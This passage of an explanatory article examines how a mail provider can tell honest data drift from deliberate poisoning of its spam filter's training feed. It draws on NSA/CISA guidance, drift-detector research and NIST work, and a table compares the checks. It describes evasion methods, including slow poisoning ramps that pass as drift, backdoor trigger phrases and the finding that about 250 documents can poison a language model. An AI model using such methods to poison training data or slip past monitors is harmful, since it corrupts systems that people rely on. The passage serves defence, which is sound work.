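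Independent sources can confirm or contradict the change. For data collected from the web, the NSA suggests trusting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many sites. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each of three sites, the chance of controlling all three is 0.0125%. But if one person runs all three sites, or two of them copy the third, their agreement is no better evidence than a single site. The rule also discards true information that appears in only one place.

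The mail provider could ask another provider whether its users have also started reporting parcel notices. If they have, the fraud is probably real. If they haven't, the result is less clear, because a genuine change can be local, as when a large company joins the service.

Trial training comes closest to answering the engineer's question. The provider trains one filter with the suspect batch and one without it, then tests both on messages that trusted reviewers have labelled. One extra training run per alarm is practical, whereas testing every record this way would take 10,000 runs.

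The result depends on the age of the test set. Suppose the set contains 2,000 messages, including 60 parcel notices, and the suspect batch has taught the new filter to treat every notice as spam. On a set labelled before the change, when 10% of the notices were spam, the new filter makes 54 mistakes on them and the old one makes 6. The new filter's error is 2.4 percentage points higher, so the batch looks poisoned even if the fraud is real. On a fresh set in which 90% of the notices are fraudulent, the new filter makes 6 mistakes and the old one makes 54. If the notices in the fresh set are mostly genuine, the new filter does worse there as well, and the provider should reject the batch.

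So the provider needs fresh messages with labels that don't come from the feed. Reviewers may have to ask the courier which notices it sent. Even then, trial training misses forged bank letters and backdoors unless the test set happens to contain a similar letter or the trigger.

### What the agencies ask for

The NSA's AI Security Center, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued the May 2025 guidance with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others to review the guidance.

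Most of its advice concerns the path data takes. Operators should verify data before taking it in, sign it on arrival, and check the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database. NSA also asks them to search for anomalies and clean the data before every training or fine-tuning run, and to protect user feedback in the same way as other training data. This last point applies to the labels in the mail feed.

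Hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, protect against one cheap attack. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace what they contain. According to the NSA, $60 can buy enough of one such dataset for an effective attack. If the list includes a hash of each original file, the operator can discard any file that has changed. The operator should keep this check fixed however much the data drifts. It can't be used for a feed like the provider's, where every message is new.

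The advice on separating drift from poisoning is less reliable. NSA says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and that abrupt, large ones are more likely to be an attack. That may hold for attackers who act quickly. But the same document lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change is abrupt. An attacker who raises the share of spam by half a percentage point a day also produces a gradual change that looks like drift under this rule.

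NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. This may not help much for language models, since Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model regardless of how much clean text it was trained on.

In their voluntary guidance for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious about cleaning the data. They say it works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. For targeted poisoning, they also recommend access controls and provenance records. They mention differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record, but warn that it can make the model less accurate.

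### Choosing blind spots that don't overlap

Combining checks helps only if they miss different changes, because the combination can miss only the changes that every check misses. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out which changes a detector misses if it compares the average data in two windows. If both windows slide along the stream and each is a week long, the detector misses any pattern that repeats every week. If one window is a frozen reference, the detector misses a weekly pattern only if the pattern's average equals the reference's. These blind spots don't depend on how the detector measures the distance between the windows.

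In 500 runs on artificial streams, the detectors missed the changes that the theory predicted they would miss, with one exception. Hinder and colleagues also made use of a blind spot when looking for leaks in a water network. A detector with one-day windows reported every weekend, because people use water differently then, while one with one-week windows mainly reported the leak. The mail provider can ignore its weekly cycle in the same way by comparing whole weeks, but this also hides a burst of poison on Monday if opposite changes on Thursday cancel it, whereas a daily check would detect both.

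The table below shows the results of running five versions of the mail feed through the hand-set limits on domain age and spam share, the seven-day rolling limit, CUSUM with its earlier settings, and a record-level check that drops impossible values and records far from their class average. The results leave out random noise.

| Feed | Fixed thresholds | Rolling limit | Frozen reference with CUSUM | Record-level check |
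|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain age switches from days to hours overnight | Hold: 45% of ages exceed the limit | Hold: the mean jumps from 1,200 to 28,800 | Hold: the first day's deviation is enough | Partial: drops the impossible ages, keeps wrong ones that look possible |
| Spam grows honestly by half a point a month | Accept for ten months, then hold nearly every day | Accept: the reference follows the growth | False alarm on day 32: small deviations add up | Accept: each message is ordinary |
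| Spam is 29% on weekdays and 32.5% at weekends | Accept: both values are in range | Accept: the past week contains both values | Accept, but only because of the weekend correction | Accept: each message is ordinary |
| An attacker raises spam by half a point a day | Accept for ten days, then hold | Accept: the limit widens along with the ramp | Hold on day 4: the total reaches 8 | Accept, if the attacker copies ordinary messages |
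| 50 spam messages with a trigger phrase carry the label "legitimate" | Accept: the share of spam falls by only 0.15 points | Accept: the change is within normal variation | Accept: the change is smaller than the daily deduction | Uncertain: depends on whether the phrase makes the records stand out |

For the change of units, the range rule is the most useful check because it identifies the broken column. The record-level check shouldn't act alone, because it would drop 45% of the records and train the filter on the rest, whose ages are also 24 times too large. A limit on the share of dropped records, say 1%, would hold the batch instead.

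The checks in the table can separate honest growth from the poisoned ramp only by speed. The rolling limit accepts both, while the fixed thresholds and CUSUM eventually stop both. An attacker who raises spam by half a point a month would get the same results as the honest feed. Against the faster ramp, CUSUM lets through about 440 poisoned messages before its alarm and the fixed thresholds about 4,100, while the rolling limit never stops the attack. The provider can therefore use CUSUM to decide when a person should look at the feed, and fresh labels to decide whether to move the reference. The hand-set range remains as a limit in case that person makes a mistake.

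The rolling limit is still useful for catching unforeseen faults, such as software replacing missing ages with zeros. The provider can give it a 28-day window to reduce false alarms with little downside, because the provider doesn't rely on this check to stop a ramp.

The trigger phrase requires a defence that works without an alarm. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' outputs by vote. The mail provider could train one filter on each of the last 30 days, so that poison arriving on a single day affects only one vote in 30. If the filters judge a message to be spam by 22 votes to 8, an attacker would have to change seven votes to force a tie. This method reduces accuracy, because each filter learns from 10,000 messages instead of 300,000.

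An attacker can still reach all 30 filters by sending the 50 messages every day. That takes 1,500 reports in a month, so capping reports from each account and keeping a running total of reports from new accounts would make the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice.
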